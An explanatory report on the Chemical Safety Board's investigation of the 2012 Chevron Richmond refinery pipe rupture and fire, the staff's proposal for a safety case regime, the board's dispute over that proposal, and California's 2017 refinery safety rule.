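# The Chemical Safety Board's Chevron Richmond investigation and its safety case proposal

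## The 2012 fire and why the rules in force did not prevent it

On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California. Hot oil escaped, formed a vapor cloud around 19 workers and caught fire. All 19 survived, but smoke spread over the surrounding towns, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The fire also led to a dispute about regulation. Staff of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the fire, came to believe California should make each refinery prove to a regulator that it had reduced its risks far enough, an approach known as a safety case regime.

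The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board or CSB, is an independent agency. The president appoints its board members with the Senate's consent. It investigates serious chemical accidents, looking at problems from broken equipment to weak regulations and industry standards. It has no power to compel anyone. The CSB (2015) says it issues no citations or fines and makes recommendations to companies, trade bodies, unions and regulators.

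The CSB published three reports on the Richmond fire. The interim report covered the technical causes and the gaps in safety management. Staff released a draft on April 15, 2013, and the board approved it that Friday at a long public hearing in Richmond (Richmond Confidential, *Feds approve results of Chevron fire investigation*, 2013). The regulatory report, on California's rules, went through drafts in December 2013 and May 2014. The approved version came out in November 2014 after a unanimous vote (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire*, 2014). The final report, on Chevron's organization and its emergency response, followed in January 2015.

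### How the pipe failed

The refinery's #4 Crude Unit does the first step in refining, which is to heat crude oil and separate it by boiling point in a column. Light gas oil, one of the streams leaving the column, flowed through piping called the #4 sidecut line. The part that burst was a straight piece of 8-inch pipe, 52 inches long. The oil inside it was at about 640°F, hot enough to ignite in air without a spark.

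Nearly all crude oil contains sulfur compounds, and above about 450°F these react with the iron in steel. The reaction, called sulfidation corrosion, leaves a scale of iron sulfide on the inside of the pipe, much as oxygen leaves rust, and gradually thins the wall. In steel with more than 2 percent chromium, the scale slows further corrosion. The #4 sidecut line was carbon steel, with at most 0.4 percent chromium. The CSB's final report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), calculates that at 630°F carbon steel corrodes about nine times as fast as "9-Chrome", a steel with 9 percent chromium, and about 120 times as fast as stainless steel with 18 percent.

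Silicon content also matters, because carbon steel with less than 0.10 percent silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more. The 52-inch component that burst had 0.01 percent, while the elbow welded to it had 0.16 percent and had thinned far less. Refineries usually measure wall thickness at elbows and other fittings, where turbulence normally wears the metal fastest, but fittings also tend to contain more silicon, so the readings misled inspectors about the rest of the pipe. Chevron had 19 measuring points on the 8-inch line and none on the component that burst.

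The pipe wall was 0.322 inch thick when Chevron installed it in 1976. According to the CSB's draft interim report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), the wall lost about a third of that thickness in its first 26 years and another 57 percent of the original thickness in the ten years after 2002, more than four times the earlier yearly rate. By 2012 only 0.03 inch remained at the thinnest point. Conditions in the line had become more corrosive. In 1991 Chevron retired equipment that had removed hydrogen sulfide, the most aggressive of the sulfur compounds. The temperature rose during the 1990s, and the refinery took in crude with more sulfur.

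At about 3:50 p.m. on the day of the fire, an operator on a routine round found a puddle under the line, which was leaking about 40 drops a minute. Operators could not isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit. Supervisors thought the leak was serious but too small to justify a shutdown, and they called the refinery's fire department. Inspectors told the group that sulfidation was thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements indicated its wall was thick enough to last until 2016. The group therefore suspected a local cause, such as rubbing against a pipe support, and considered clamping the leak.

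To find the leak, responders had to strip off the insulation. They first pulled at it from the ground with a hooked pole and stopped when the pipe moved. The CSB later matched the pole's tip to an apparent puncture in the failed component. Contractors then put up a scaffold, from which two firefighters cut away the metal sheathing until oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Hose crews put out the fire and then, on instructions from operations staff, sprayed the remaining insulation to knock it off. The drip had become a spray, and managers decided to shut down the unit, which takes hours.

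A dense, hot cloud enveloped 19 employees, some of whom crawled out along their hoses. The cloud ignited about two minutes later, at 6:33 p.m. Eighteen of the employees had already escaped. The other, a firefighter sitting in an engine 65 feet from the leak, escaped through the flames in protective gear. Six employees suffered minor injuries. Officials advised residents of Richmond, North Richmond and San Pablo to stay indoors from 6:38 until 11:12 p.m., and hospitals later admitted about 20 of the people who sought treatment.

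Chevron had no written protocol for responding to leaks. The one it wrote afterwards would require a shutdown in the same circumstances. The journalist Jaxon Van Derbeken (2013) reported in *Chevron fire report shows troubled history* that the company, in its own investigation, acknowledged mishandling the leak and not recognizing that the rupture could widen.

### Ten years of advice

The group under the pipe trusted measurements from the wrong places, and so had the refinery's planners, more than once, over the previous decade.

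In 2002 a Chevron employee noticed that the #4 sidecut line was running hotter than before and warned of faster corrosion. An inspector followed up by measuring the 52-inch component, which was not a regular measuring point, and found that it had lost a third of its wall thickness. The inspector recommended replacing the line with chromium steel at the next major shutdown, due in 2007. Management praised the discovery as "a save". Under Chevron's inspection guidelines, however, such extra measurements went into a notes field rather than the data that planners consulted, and nobody measured the component again.

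In February 2006 a team of engineers advised inspecting the whole line with new monitoring devices. Chevron installed them on a stretch that did not include the 52-inch component, and when the devices proved unreliable, it did not inspect every component by hand. That year Chevron also opened a management of change review, which checks the safety effects of an alteration before a plant makes it, for the pipe replacement the inspector had recommended. The description of the change covered the entire line, but the authorized work covered only the section beyond the pumps. Chevron replaced that section with 9-Chrome in 2007 and left the section between the column and the pumps, which contained the thinned component, in service.

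A more direct warning came in January 2007, when another low-silicon carbon steel pipe in the same unit failed from sulfidation. The resulting fire injured a worker and led to an order for residents to stay indoors. Chevron told Contra Costa County that it had upgraded the metal as an "inherently safer solution". Inherently safer design means removing or reducing a hazard instead of guarding against it, for example by using a metal that resists corrosion. The CSB learned that Chevron had upgraded only the piece of pipe that had failed.

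Chevron's metallurgists had led the writing of the industry's guidance on sulfidation, and in 2009 they advised the company's refineries to measure every component of their high-risk lines once. The #4 sidecut line was in the highest priority class. Richmond's materials staff asked to replace it with 9-Chrome at the 2011 shutdown instead, but the planning team refused. The team accepted only work that the unit needed in order to run for another five years, and the existing measurements, mostly from elbows, suggested that the pipe would last that long. The CSB noted that planners turned down requests for lack of hard data even when the work was meant to collect that data. During the same shutdown, Chevron found parts of the adjoining 12-inch line so thin that it had to replace them at once. The 8-inch line was the same age and material and carried the same oil, but Chevron did not go on to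 check it.

The staff who made these requests could have appealed to the unit's manager but never did, and the CSB could not say whether an appeal would have succeeded. There is stronger evidence that a full inspection would have been worth its cost. After the fire, Chevron inspected 4,600 components in the crude unit and found four more that were corroding faster than the pipe around them. The CSB reported that a piping sample at the company's El Segundo refinery, which has a nearly identical crude unit, had thinned from 0.322 to 0.12 inch.

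### The 2009 hazard analysis

The federal and Californian rules on process safety management (PSM), which date from 1992, were written for this kind of danger and aim to prevent major releases of hazardous chemicals. The state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, enforces the Californian version. The rules center on the process hazard analysis, in which a team works through a plant piece by piece and asks what could depart from normal operation. For each departure, the team records the causes, the consequences and the safeguards, meaning the equipment or procedures that should prevent or limit harm.

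Chevron analyzed the crude unit in this way in 2009. The team considered a leak or rupture of the #4 sidecut line but did not name corrosion as a possible cause. The company's corrosion experts did not take part. The safeguards the team recorded included suitable metal, "effective maintenance and inspection programs" and extra wall thickness to allow for corrosion. As the CSB put it, these were "merely listed"; the team did not evaluate them or document that they worked.

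Chevron's files held reasons to doubt every entry. The inspector's recommendation after the 2002 measurement gave 550°F as the upper limit for carbon steel in this service, and the line was running more than 90 degrees above that. The inspection program had no measuring point on the one component that Chevron knew was thinning, which had already lost a third of its wall thickness. The CSB argued in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* that a closer analysis of the safeguards could have shown the need for a better metal. That result was not certain, since the planners had seen some of this evidence and declined to act on it.

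The rules did not require such an analysis. In the May 2014 draft of the CSB's regulatory report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire*, staff distinguished two kinds of rule. An activity-based rule requires a company to complete a task, whether or not the task reduces risk. A goal-setting rule sets a required result, such as an acceptable level of risk, and lets the company choose how to achieve it, but the company must show that its methods do so. The staff wrote that regulators had intended PSM to be goal-setting, but that in practice it was mainly activity-based. Companies had to identify, evaluate and control hazards, but PSM did not specify how far they had to reduce a risk or require them to show that a safeguard was effective.

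The 2009 analysis was largely complete as an activity, since a team had met, gone through the deviations and filled in the safeguards. Under a goal-setting rule, Chevron would also have had to support the claim that it had "effective maintenance and inspection programs". The natural evidence was thickness measurements from every component of the line, which Chevron did not have.

Cal/OSHA followed the wording of the rules in its response to the fire. It issued 25 citations, with proposed fines of nearly $1 million. Only one of the citations for the fire concerned the hazard analysis, and it was for overlooking hazards from neighboring units. The agency did not cite Chevron for leaving its safeguards untested or for narrowing the 2006 change review.

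The state's rules also did not favor strong safeguards over weak ones. Safety engineers rank safeguards in a hierarchy of controls, with inherently safer design first, then passive features of the equipment, active devices such as alarms, and finally procedures. Inspection is a procedure, so Chevron was relying on the lowest-ranked kind of safeguard. Switching to 9-Chrome would have slowed the corrosion and removed the variation that silicon causes, but inspection would still have been necessary. In February 2012, a 9-Chrome pipe failed from sulfidation at a BP refinery in Cherry Point, Washington, in a line without regular flow where hydrogen sulfide had collected.

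The city of Richmond had gone further than the state. Its Industrial Safety Ordinance set refineries the goal of adopting inherently safer systems "to the greatest extent feasible", but the duty arose only with a hazard analysis or a new process, and a company that called its existing equipment inherently safer did not have to document why. Chevron used a county checklist to comply. In answer to the prompt about corrosion-resistant material, it wrote that its pipes had a conservative wall thickness and a corrosion allowance, and to the one about off-site impacts, that the unit "is located at a distance from public areas". County inspectors, who enforced the ordinance for the city, audited the refinery in 2011 and accepted its analyses even though such answers were unsupported, so the ordinance's goal achieved little.

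Limited enforcement may explain part of the failure. Between 2006 and the fire, Cal/OSHA made three planned inspections at Richmond, spent 150 inspector-hours on them in total, and issued no citations. Federal inspections of refineries under a special program from 2007 to 2011 took about 1,000 hours each and found an average of 11.2 violations. Longer inspections at Richmond might well have found breaches of the existing rules. But as the CSB read those rules, no provision would have allowed even a thorough inspector to cite the refinery for an untested safeguard.

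### The interim recommendations to California

The interim report contained six recommendations to California's governor and legislature, numbered R9 to R14 in the CSB's *Chevron Refinery Fire*, the agency's web page on the accident. They asked the state to:

- require a "damage mechanism hazard review" as part of every refinery's hazard analysis, in which qualified people look for corrosion, cracking and other ways that equipment can deteriorate (R9);
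- make refineries report safety indicators to regulators, such as how much of the work arising from those reviews they had completed (R10);
- set up a joint program of several agencies, with public reporting, to which refineries would have to give technical reasons for delaying proposed repairs (R11);
- require each hazard analysis to document the methods and reasoning behind any claim that a safeguard will be effective (R12);
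- require a documented analysis of inherently safer options, using the hierarchy of controls, for hazard analyses, changes, rebuilds and significant repairs (R13);
- confirm that Chevron was carrying out the damage mechanism reviews at its California refineries (R14).

R12 would have caught the 2009 entry on inspection programs, and R11 would have put the refusals of 2007 and 2011 before a regulator. Most of the six recommendations still prescribe tasks, but R13 also sets an aim for the analysis, which is to drive the risk of major accidents "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard taken from safety law abroad. The CSB added that it was still examining whether California should adopt the safety case, which would base the state's whole system of refinery regulation on that standard.

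## The safety case regime that CSB staff proposed, and the dispute over it

By December 2013, CSB staff had drafted a report on regulation recommending that California adopt a safety case regime for its refineries. The board put off a vote, and the staff repeated the proposal in a second draft in May 2014. Under this regime, a company must "convince the regulator that its strategy for managing safety is satisfactory", in the words of Andrew Hopkins, an Australian safety researcher whom the staff quoted. Under the rules that applied at Richmond, however, a refinery could operate for years without any official approving its hazard analysis.

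### The foreign models

The staff pointed California to the United Kingdom, Australia and Norway, whose systems differ.

Britain regulates oil platforms and onshore plants separately. It introduced offshore safety cases after explosions and fire killed 167 workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that detailed prescriptive rules had hampered flexibility and innovation, and recommended that every operator demonstrate the safety of its installation. Regulations followed in 1992. The operator submits a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, which must accept it before the installation can run.

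The Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations (COMAH) of 1999, which implemented a European directive, cover British refineries and require them to submit a safety report. British rules from 1984 had asked companies to describe their safety systems, while COMAH requires them to demonstrate that the systems are adequate. Companies must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, which HSE interprets as reducing risk to ALARP. COMAH is therefore the closest model for California, but most of the evidence the staff cited came from offshore.

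Norway changed its rules after the Alexander Kielland, a floating hostel for oil workers, capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. Its Petroleum Safety Authority sets goals for platforms and some onshore plants, and companies must choose the measures that reduce risk most unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the risk reduction. Companies do not submit a safety case for acceptance, but the authority expects them to prepare one and produce it for audits. The CSB staff acknowledged that Norway's system is not called a safety case regime, but treated it as closely related.

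### How a company's case becomes an inspection plan

The company identifies the major accidents its plant could cause. It estimates how likely and severe they are, describes its controls, and argues that these reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under British guidance, the company should also explain how it has applied inherently safer design, including in its choice of materials and its management of corrosion.

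The CSB's *Response to Board questions regarding the effectiveness of safety case* describes a March 2014 visit to Britain, where staff learned how HSE handles these documents. For an onshore plant, inspectors first look at the hazards, the worst cases and the ALARP argument. Specialists in fields such as process safety and human factors then examine the controls, using a manual that companies also receive. The specialists meet to decide whether the report has any "serious deficiencies", which often include problems with the mechanical integrity of equipment. HSE can then issue an improvement notice requiring the company to correct them.

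One lead inspector told the visitors that almost 100 percent of first submissions failed, but the CSB staff gave no figure for HSE as a whole. The inspector's account suggests that a company's first submission starts a negotiation in which inspectors press for further reductions in risk. HSE staff thought this exchange was more valuable than the finished document.

HSE also uses the assessment to decide what to check at the plant. Onshore inspectors spend roughly 70 percent of their time on inspections, and each refinery receives 10 to 15 a year. The inspectors send an agenda about four weeks ahead so that the right specialists are on site. They then compare what the company does with what it wrote. If they find a serious enough deficiency, they can shut the process down, which HSE does onshore three or four times a year.

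The company remains responsible for safety after the regulator approves its safety case. HSE's offshore guidance explains that acceptance means the regulator considers the company's approach capable of controlling the risk if carried out, but does not vouch for the result. The company must also revise the safety case when the plant changes or new technical knowledge emerges.

The CSB staff listed seven features that they thought an effective regime needed:

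- a company that bears responsibility for safety and makes a written case for it;
- continuous reduction of risk to ALARP;
- the ability to adapt and improve without new legislation;
- active participation by workers, including elected safety representatives;
- safety indicators that companies and regulators use to improve performance;
- assessment, verification and intervention by the regulator;
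- a regulator that is independent, competent and well funded.

To illustrate the third feature, the staff described the 2005 explosions at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, which injured more than 40 people after a gasoline tank was overfilled. Investigators recommended automatic devices to stop overfilling. Industry, unions and regulators agreed on a new standard, and HSE published it in 2009 without changing the underlying law. In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency took an average of seven years to issue a significant standard between 1981 and 2010.

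### What ALARP requires

In the 1949 British case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith interpreted "reasonably practicable" by weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may stop reducing the risk only when there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the burden far outweighing the risk. A company must therefore adopt some measures that cost more than their expected benefit.

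HSE gives a worked example in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist*. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values the prevention of one death at £1,336,800, so eliminating the risk of death is worth:

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

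The same calculation for the injuries, with lower values for each, brings the total to about £9,300. HSE then multiplies this total by a "disproportion factor" of 10 because the consequences are so severe, and the company would have to justify using a smaller factor. The company might therefore reasonably have to spend about £93,000 to remove the hazard.

The result depends heavily on the estimated probability. If the explosion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the same method would support spending about £9.3 million.

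Inspectors seldom judge ALARP by calculation alone. HSE told the visiting CSB staff that existing standards and best practice determine it most of the time. HSE can demand more than good practice. When a new standard appears, an existing plant must meet it or show that it can control the risk as well by other means. The CSB staff cited this mixture of methods in reply to American critics who had called ALARP a purely quantitative test that protected people too little.

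### Would the regime have caught Chevron's failures?

The staff set out how a safety case regime would have dealt with each failure at Richmond. When Chevron narrowed its 2006 change review, it would have had to show that its procedure for managing changes controlled the risk. After the 2007 pipe failure, the requirement to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would have obliged Chevron to apply the lesson beyond the one piece of pipe. The 2009 hazard analysis would have had to include the most effective practicable safeguards. In slides for the January 2014 public meeting (CSB, 2014), staff told the board that the regime would let California require refineries to carry out "their own technically sound recommendations" or replace vulnerable carbon steel.

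The staff also thought a safety case regulator could deal better with weak industry standards. The industry's sulfidation guidance recommended inspecting every component of high-risk piping, but it used "should" throughout and never "shall". After the fire, Cal/OSHA cited Chevron for failing to follow the guidance, under a rule that inspections must meet good engineering practice. The CSB staff doubted that the citation would survive, partly because a judge had thrown out federal citations against BP that relied on a particular standard. A regulator with the power to reject a safety case could have refused to accept the guidance as sufficient.

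That power helps only if the regulator knows what to ask. Chevron had measured the pipe in the wrong places and so believed it would last until 2016. If Chevron had used that belief in a safety case, the estimated chance of a rupture would have been low, and a new pipe might not have seemed worth the cost under the method in HSE's example. An inspector would have had to ask which components the measurements covered. A specialist in mechanical integrity who visited often could well have asked, but the county's inspectors had accepted equally unsupported answers in 2011.

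Stephen Gill, who had worked under the British system, thought the failure at Chevron was "just as likely to have happened in a safety case regime". In comments quoted at length in *Response to Investigation Supervisors Memo* (Griffon and Rosenberg, 2014), he observed that parts of Chevron understood the hazard and had specified the right controls, but that the inspection department, the shutdown planners and others failed between them to get the work done.

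Gill explains how the company failed but leaves out the outside inspector who might have found the gap. In its investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the CSB had reported that British teams spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections of each refinery. Cal/OSHA had spent only 150 inspector-hours at Richmond in more than six years. The regime would probably have improved the odds of finding the thin pipe, but much of that improvement would have come from more and better inspectors, whom California could also have hired under its existing rules.

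### The evidence on effectiveness

The staff found few independent studies, and those they described dealt mainly with offshore installations. A 1999 evaluation for HSE, known as the Aberdeen report, examined accidents from 1990 to 1997 and found that they decreased after the offshore regulations came in. The report cautioned that it could not separate the effect of the regulations from those of oil prices, drilling activity and the industry's own initiatives. Reported accident rates in British and Norwegian waters both fell until 1994 and then rose slightly. Only Britain had adopted safety cases, so the shared pattern is a reason to suspect other causes.

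HSE's database of offshore oil and gas leaks held more than 4,000 releases since 1992, and the CSB staff's chart showed the total declining between 2000 and 2013. But reporting was voluntary, and the chart did not compare Britain with a country under different rules. The British offshore trade association told the visiting staff that releases had roughly halved over three years but were rising again, and that it was trying to find out why.

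The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked in the offshore industry were more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. They also count deaths of all kinds, not only those from major accidents. The CSB staff themselves warned against judging the risk of major accidents by injury rates, since BP's Texas City refinery had its best injury record at around the time of the explosion that killed 15 people there.

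Other evidence counted against the regime. HSE's own review of offshore installations from 2004 to 2007 found serious problems in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, and British regulators and commissions found corroded pipes and valves where companies had put off repairs. These failings resemble Chevron's. The CSB staff replied that no system is perfect and that the British one had adapted, notably through an HSE inspection program on aging equipment that began in 2010. The regulator did notice the problem, but operators had neglected such equipment for years under accepted safety cases.

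The staff had very little evidence that safety cases made refineries safer. Britain's refining trade association recorded fewer serious process safety events between 2010 and 2012, but the country had only seven refineries, and the figures began more than a decade after COMAH took effect. Norway had eight onshore facilities, too few for its regulator to identify trends. The reinsurer Swiss Re had found that US refineries' accident losses were three times those in a group of other countries, but the group included Saudi Arabia, Japan and Egypt as well as Europe, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of safety cases.

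The staff pointed out that major accidents are so rare that even a successful regime might have little visible effect on the statistics. This is a fair explanation for the lack of proof. The evidence justified considering the regime, but it was still too thin to show that the regime would make Californian refineries safer.

### The objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies system safety, had made a similar criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She found little empirical evidence that safety cases worked better than other methods, and warned of confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and discount the rest. She wanted analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Before the January meeting, she also sent some board members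 a letter about the CSB's recommendations.

The staff answered the first point by citing the offshore record, with caveats. As for bias, they listed among the dangers of the transition that companies might try to justify their existing controls instead of seeking improvements. They relied on inspectors to prevent this and wrote that the regime's "real strength" lay in competent regulators testing companies' claims. They gave the same answer to the legal scholar Rena Steinzor and others, who feared that safety cases would amount to self-regulation, but conceded that this criticism would be valid without a competent regulator.

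Their defense therefore depended on whether California had the resources for such a regulator. John Bresland, a former CSB chairman who disclosed working as a contractor for Chevron, raised that question. The CSB staff's own figures show that the state was far short. At the time of the fire, Cal/OSHA's process safety unit had seven inspectors and a manager for nearly 1,700 sites, including 14 refineries, and only one of the eight had a technical degree. Matching the British rate would mean 140 to 210 refinery inspections a year. HSE needed 100 to 300 hours just to assess a typical new offshore safety case.

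The staff replied that California had already authorized a fee on refineries to help pay for at least 15 new positions. They recommended salaries competitive with what refineries pay, and cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must recover at least 90 percent of its budget from the companies it oversees. These were plausible ways to pay for a regulator, but recruiting enough specialists would still take time, and the staff acknowledged the transition might take several years.

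Industry was divided. A Shell representative told the CSB in 2010 that the company used safety cases worldwide and valued having to demonstrate that its controls were effective. The British offshore trade association defended Britain's safety case regime against proposed European changes. But *Rebuilding Trust* (2014), a memo by the CSB's investigation supervisors, reports that Chevron's outside lawyers conferred with Leveson about submitting the critical letter. The staff cited the support of companies abroad to argue that American refiners could work under the regime, though such support does not show that the regime reduces accidents.

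Kim Nibarger of the United Steelworkers, which represents many refinery workers, saw merit in safety cases but thought that strengthening the weak parts of the existing rules might help workers sooner. The CSB staff had argued in their slides that "tweaking regulations" is slow and incorporates only the lessons of the latest accidents.

### The vote to postpone, and the visit to Britain

The board had three members when it met in Richmond on January 15, 2014: chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso, Mark Griffon, and Beth Rosenberg. About five hours into the meeting, Griffon produced a typed motion to postpone the vote on the report. Rosenberg seconded it, and it passed 2–1. The motion gave staff 120 days to answer a list of questions and told them to convene an independent expert panel to assess the evidence on refineries and the difficulties of implementing the regime.

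The investigation supervisors were furious. They wrote in their February memo that Rosenberg had promised to support the report only hours earlier, and that half the issues in the motion came from a letter by Congressman George Miller that the supervisors had first seen that day. They also accused Griffon of trying to slow down reports because finished ones made the chairman look good. Griffon and Rosenberg disputed many of these claims and replied that they wanted reports of the highest quality. They wrote that comments had been arriving until the last minute, and that one of the agency's own expert reviewers, Michael Baram of Boston University, had found the draft unbalanced because it described the problems of American programs but not those of the British one. Because relations were so poor, the vote may not reflect what the two members thought of safety cases.

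Staff did not convene the panel. They argued that a similar one after the Texas City explosion had cost about $30 million, which BP paid, and that federal rules on advisory committees would slow the process. Three staff members traveled to Britain with Griffon from March 4 to 14 and answered the questions meant for the panel themselves. They spoke to HSE inspectors, trade associations, unions and offshore workers, and returned with "a very positive view" of the onshore system. The people they spoke to were informed, but most had a stake in the regime, and the visit could not replace the independent assessment the board had requested.

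The CSB's January slides had listed public summaries of safety cases among the regime's benefits, but on the trip to Britain the staff learned that the government had withdrawn such summaries for security reasons after the attacks of September 11, 2001. New European rules would widen access from 2015. Industry representatives also told the staff that HSE's offshore inspectors challenged companies less effectively than its onshore inspectors did.

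The May draft kept the proposal largely intact but softened its opening. Staff now asked California to "supplement" the existing process safety rules with a framework based on the safety case, whereas in January they had asked it to "establish" a new one. They also wanted elected safety representatives to have the power to stop dangerous work, which workers had in Norway but not in Britain.

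## What California adopted in 2017, and the later fight over it

Cal/OSHA published a draft refinery rule on September 9, 2014, while the CSB was still debating the safety case and two months before the board approved its regulatory report. The rule California adopted in 2017 gave refineries most of the duties the board had recommended, but it did not require anyone outside the company to review the results.

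### The recommendation the board approved

The approved recommendation, R21, asked California's governor and legislature to "enhance and restructure" the process safety rules for refineries by adding eight "goal-setting attributes". The drafts had asked for a framework based on the safety case, a term that appears in neither R21 nor the press release announcing the report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014). The board also loosened the risk-reduction target to ALARP "or similar". Cal/OSHA's draft already contained a standard that might count as similar, "the greatest extent feasible".

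Much of the staff's proposal remained under other names. A refinery would still write a comprehensive hazard analysis and explain why it believed its safeguards worked. "Technically competent regulatory personnel" would review the analysis, and inspectors would check that the refinery followed it. Workers would elect safety representatives with a legally recognized role. But R21 does not require a refinery to get the regulator's acceptance, or specify what should happen if the reviewers find an analysis inadequate. In the press release, chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso complained that American companies have "a default right to operate", which R21 would have left in place.

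The same report made two other recommendations to the state, R22 on inspectors' pay and R23 on safety indicators. The CSB summary that closes R21 dates the recommendation to January 15, 2014, the day the board voted to postpone the report. That date is probably an error, because the corresponding documents for R22 and R23 give November 5, 2014.

### How section 5189.1 works

The new rule, section 5189.1 of the state's industrial safety regulations, applies only to petroleum refineries. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, the part-time body that adopts California's workplace safety rules, approved it in May 2017, and it took effect on October 1. The state's director of industrial relations called it "the most protective regulation in the nation" (Insurance Journal, 2017). A second accident had added to the pressure for new rules. According to LAist's *After refinery explosions,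 California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*, a 2015 explosion at a Torrance refinery came close to releasing a form of hydrofluoric acid, which can be deadly.

The rule keeps the hazard analysis and adds several other studies. The full text is in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*. Three of the added studies are directly relevant to the pipe that burst at Richmond.

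The first is the damage mechanism review, the study of corrosion and other deterioration that the CSB had recommended in its interim report. The review team must determine that the metal suits its use and look for operating conditions that could speed up the damage. It must also consider the inspection history, industry-wide experience and all applicable standards. At Richmond, a team would have had to check whether carbon steel suited the temperature of the #4 sidecut line and consider the industry's advice to measure every component. It could still have missed the 2002 measurement, which was recorded in a notes field. But the 2009 hazard analysis team, which lacked expertise in corrosion, would have had to address a report by people who had it.

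The second study, a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis, covers every existing process as well as major changes and new units. The team must first recommend removing each hazard "to the greatest extent feasible", then reducing what remains through inherently safer design, before it considers controls lower in the hierarchy. At Richmond, this order would probably have put 9-Chrome ahead of further inspection. The team must also look for measures that other refineries have achieved in practice. Chevron had installed 9-Chrome further along the same line in 2007, so it would have had difficulty arguing that the metal was infeasible.

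The third study is a safeguard protection analysis, in which the refinery must estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk, separately and in combination, for every scenario that could lead to a major incident. One method the rule names is Layer of Protection Analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a cause by the chance that each safeguard fails. If a cause arises once in ten years and two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, an accident should happen about once in 100,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and the rule requires them to be independent.

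In 2009, the rule would have required Chevron to put a number on its "effective maintenance and inspection programs". It calls for failure data from the site where available, and Richmond had a sulfidation failure in the same unit in 2007. A refinery without such data may use industry averages, but these would have been a poor guide to a low-silicon pipe at 640°F. The rule also sets no level of risk that the result must meet.

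The rule's provisions on recommendations may matter more than the studies, because planners at Richmond had the right advice and turned it down. A refinery may reject a recommendation from one of these teams only if it shows in writing that the analysis contains material factual errors, or that the recommendation is irrelevant to process safety or infeasible. Cost alone does not make a recommendation infeasible. The refinery may substitute another measure that is at least as protective. It must do work that requires a shutdown during the first scheduled one, unless it shows that this is infeasible.

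In 2011 the planners refused to replace the pipe on the grounds that it would last until the next shutdown. That is not a valid reason under the new rule, though they might have argued that the measurements showed the recommendation was mistaken. The rule's limits on refusal also cover only recommendations that come from a formal review, audit or investigation, so the materials staff who asked for the new pipe would have had to make their request through a damage mechanism review.

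The rule also requires that, before letting employees near a leak, a refinery isolate the equipment, shut down and depressurize, or follow predefined conditions that are at least as safe. Since Chevron had no way to isolate the pipe and no protocol for leaks, a shutdown would have been its only lawful choice under the rule on the day of the fire.

Section 5189.1 also covers people and management. Refineries must study human factors such as fatigue, staffing levels and the clarity of procedures, and assess the safety effects of lasting staff cuts before making them. At least every five years, they must also assess their safety culture, including how managers respond to hazard reports and whether bonuses discourage reporting. The refinery manager must sign the assessment report.

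Workers and their representatives take part in all of these studies and may see the supporting documents, including trade secrets. A union may choose which employees join the teams. Anyone on the site, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury. Anyone may also recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit may order one.

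The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) oversees companion rules for refineries under the California Accidental Release Prevention program (CalARP). They contain many of the same requirements but aim to protect nearby communities.

### Where the rule falls short of R21

| Subject | What the CSB asked for in R21 | What section 5189.1 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk target | ALARP "or similar" | Inherently safer design "to the greatest extent feasible"; no overall risk target |
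| Damage mechanisms | A documented review within the hazard analysis | A separate review, which the hazard analysis must address |
| Safeguards | Documented reasons for claiming they will work | A quantitative or semi-quantitative estimate of their effect |
| Regulator's review | Competent officials review each hazard analysis | The refinery supplies documents if Cal/OSHA asks |
| Inspections | Preventive audits and inspections by the regulator | The refinery audits itself every three years |
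| Workers | Elected representatives, joint committees and power to stop unsafe work | Participation in every study; power to refuse dangerous tasks and recommend a shutdown |
| Public information | A summary of each hazard analysis | No publication |

California went further than R21 on safeguards by requiring an estimate as well as reasons. Most of what it left out of R21 concerns outsiders' ability to check the company's work.

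The CSB closed R21 on July 28, 2021, with the status "Acceptable Alternative Action". In its summary, the board acknowledged that the rule did not do everything it had asked, but called it "much more robust" than the old one. The board reasoned that Cal/OSHA could obtain hazard analyses on request and could already carry out audits and inspections if it chose to. It added that the public could already get process safety information. It dismissed one of its own requests, for a system to determine when industry standards need improvement, as "neither practical nor measurable".

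The argument about inspections is hard to reconcile with the CSB's own investigation. Cal/OSHA already had the power to inspect refineries before the fire but seldom used it at Richmond. Its right to request a hazard analysis is useful only if someone qualified reads the analysis and questions the company about it. British inspectors have to assess a refinery's safety report, while California's don't have to ask for one.

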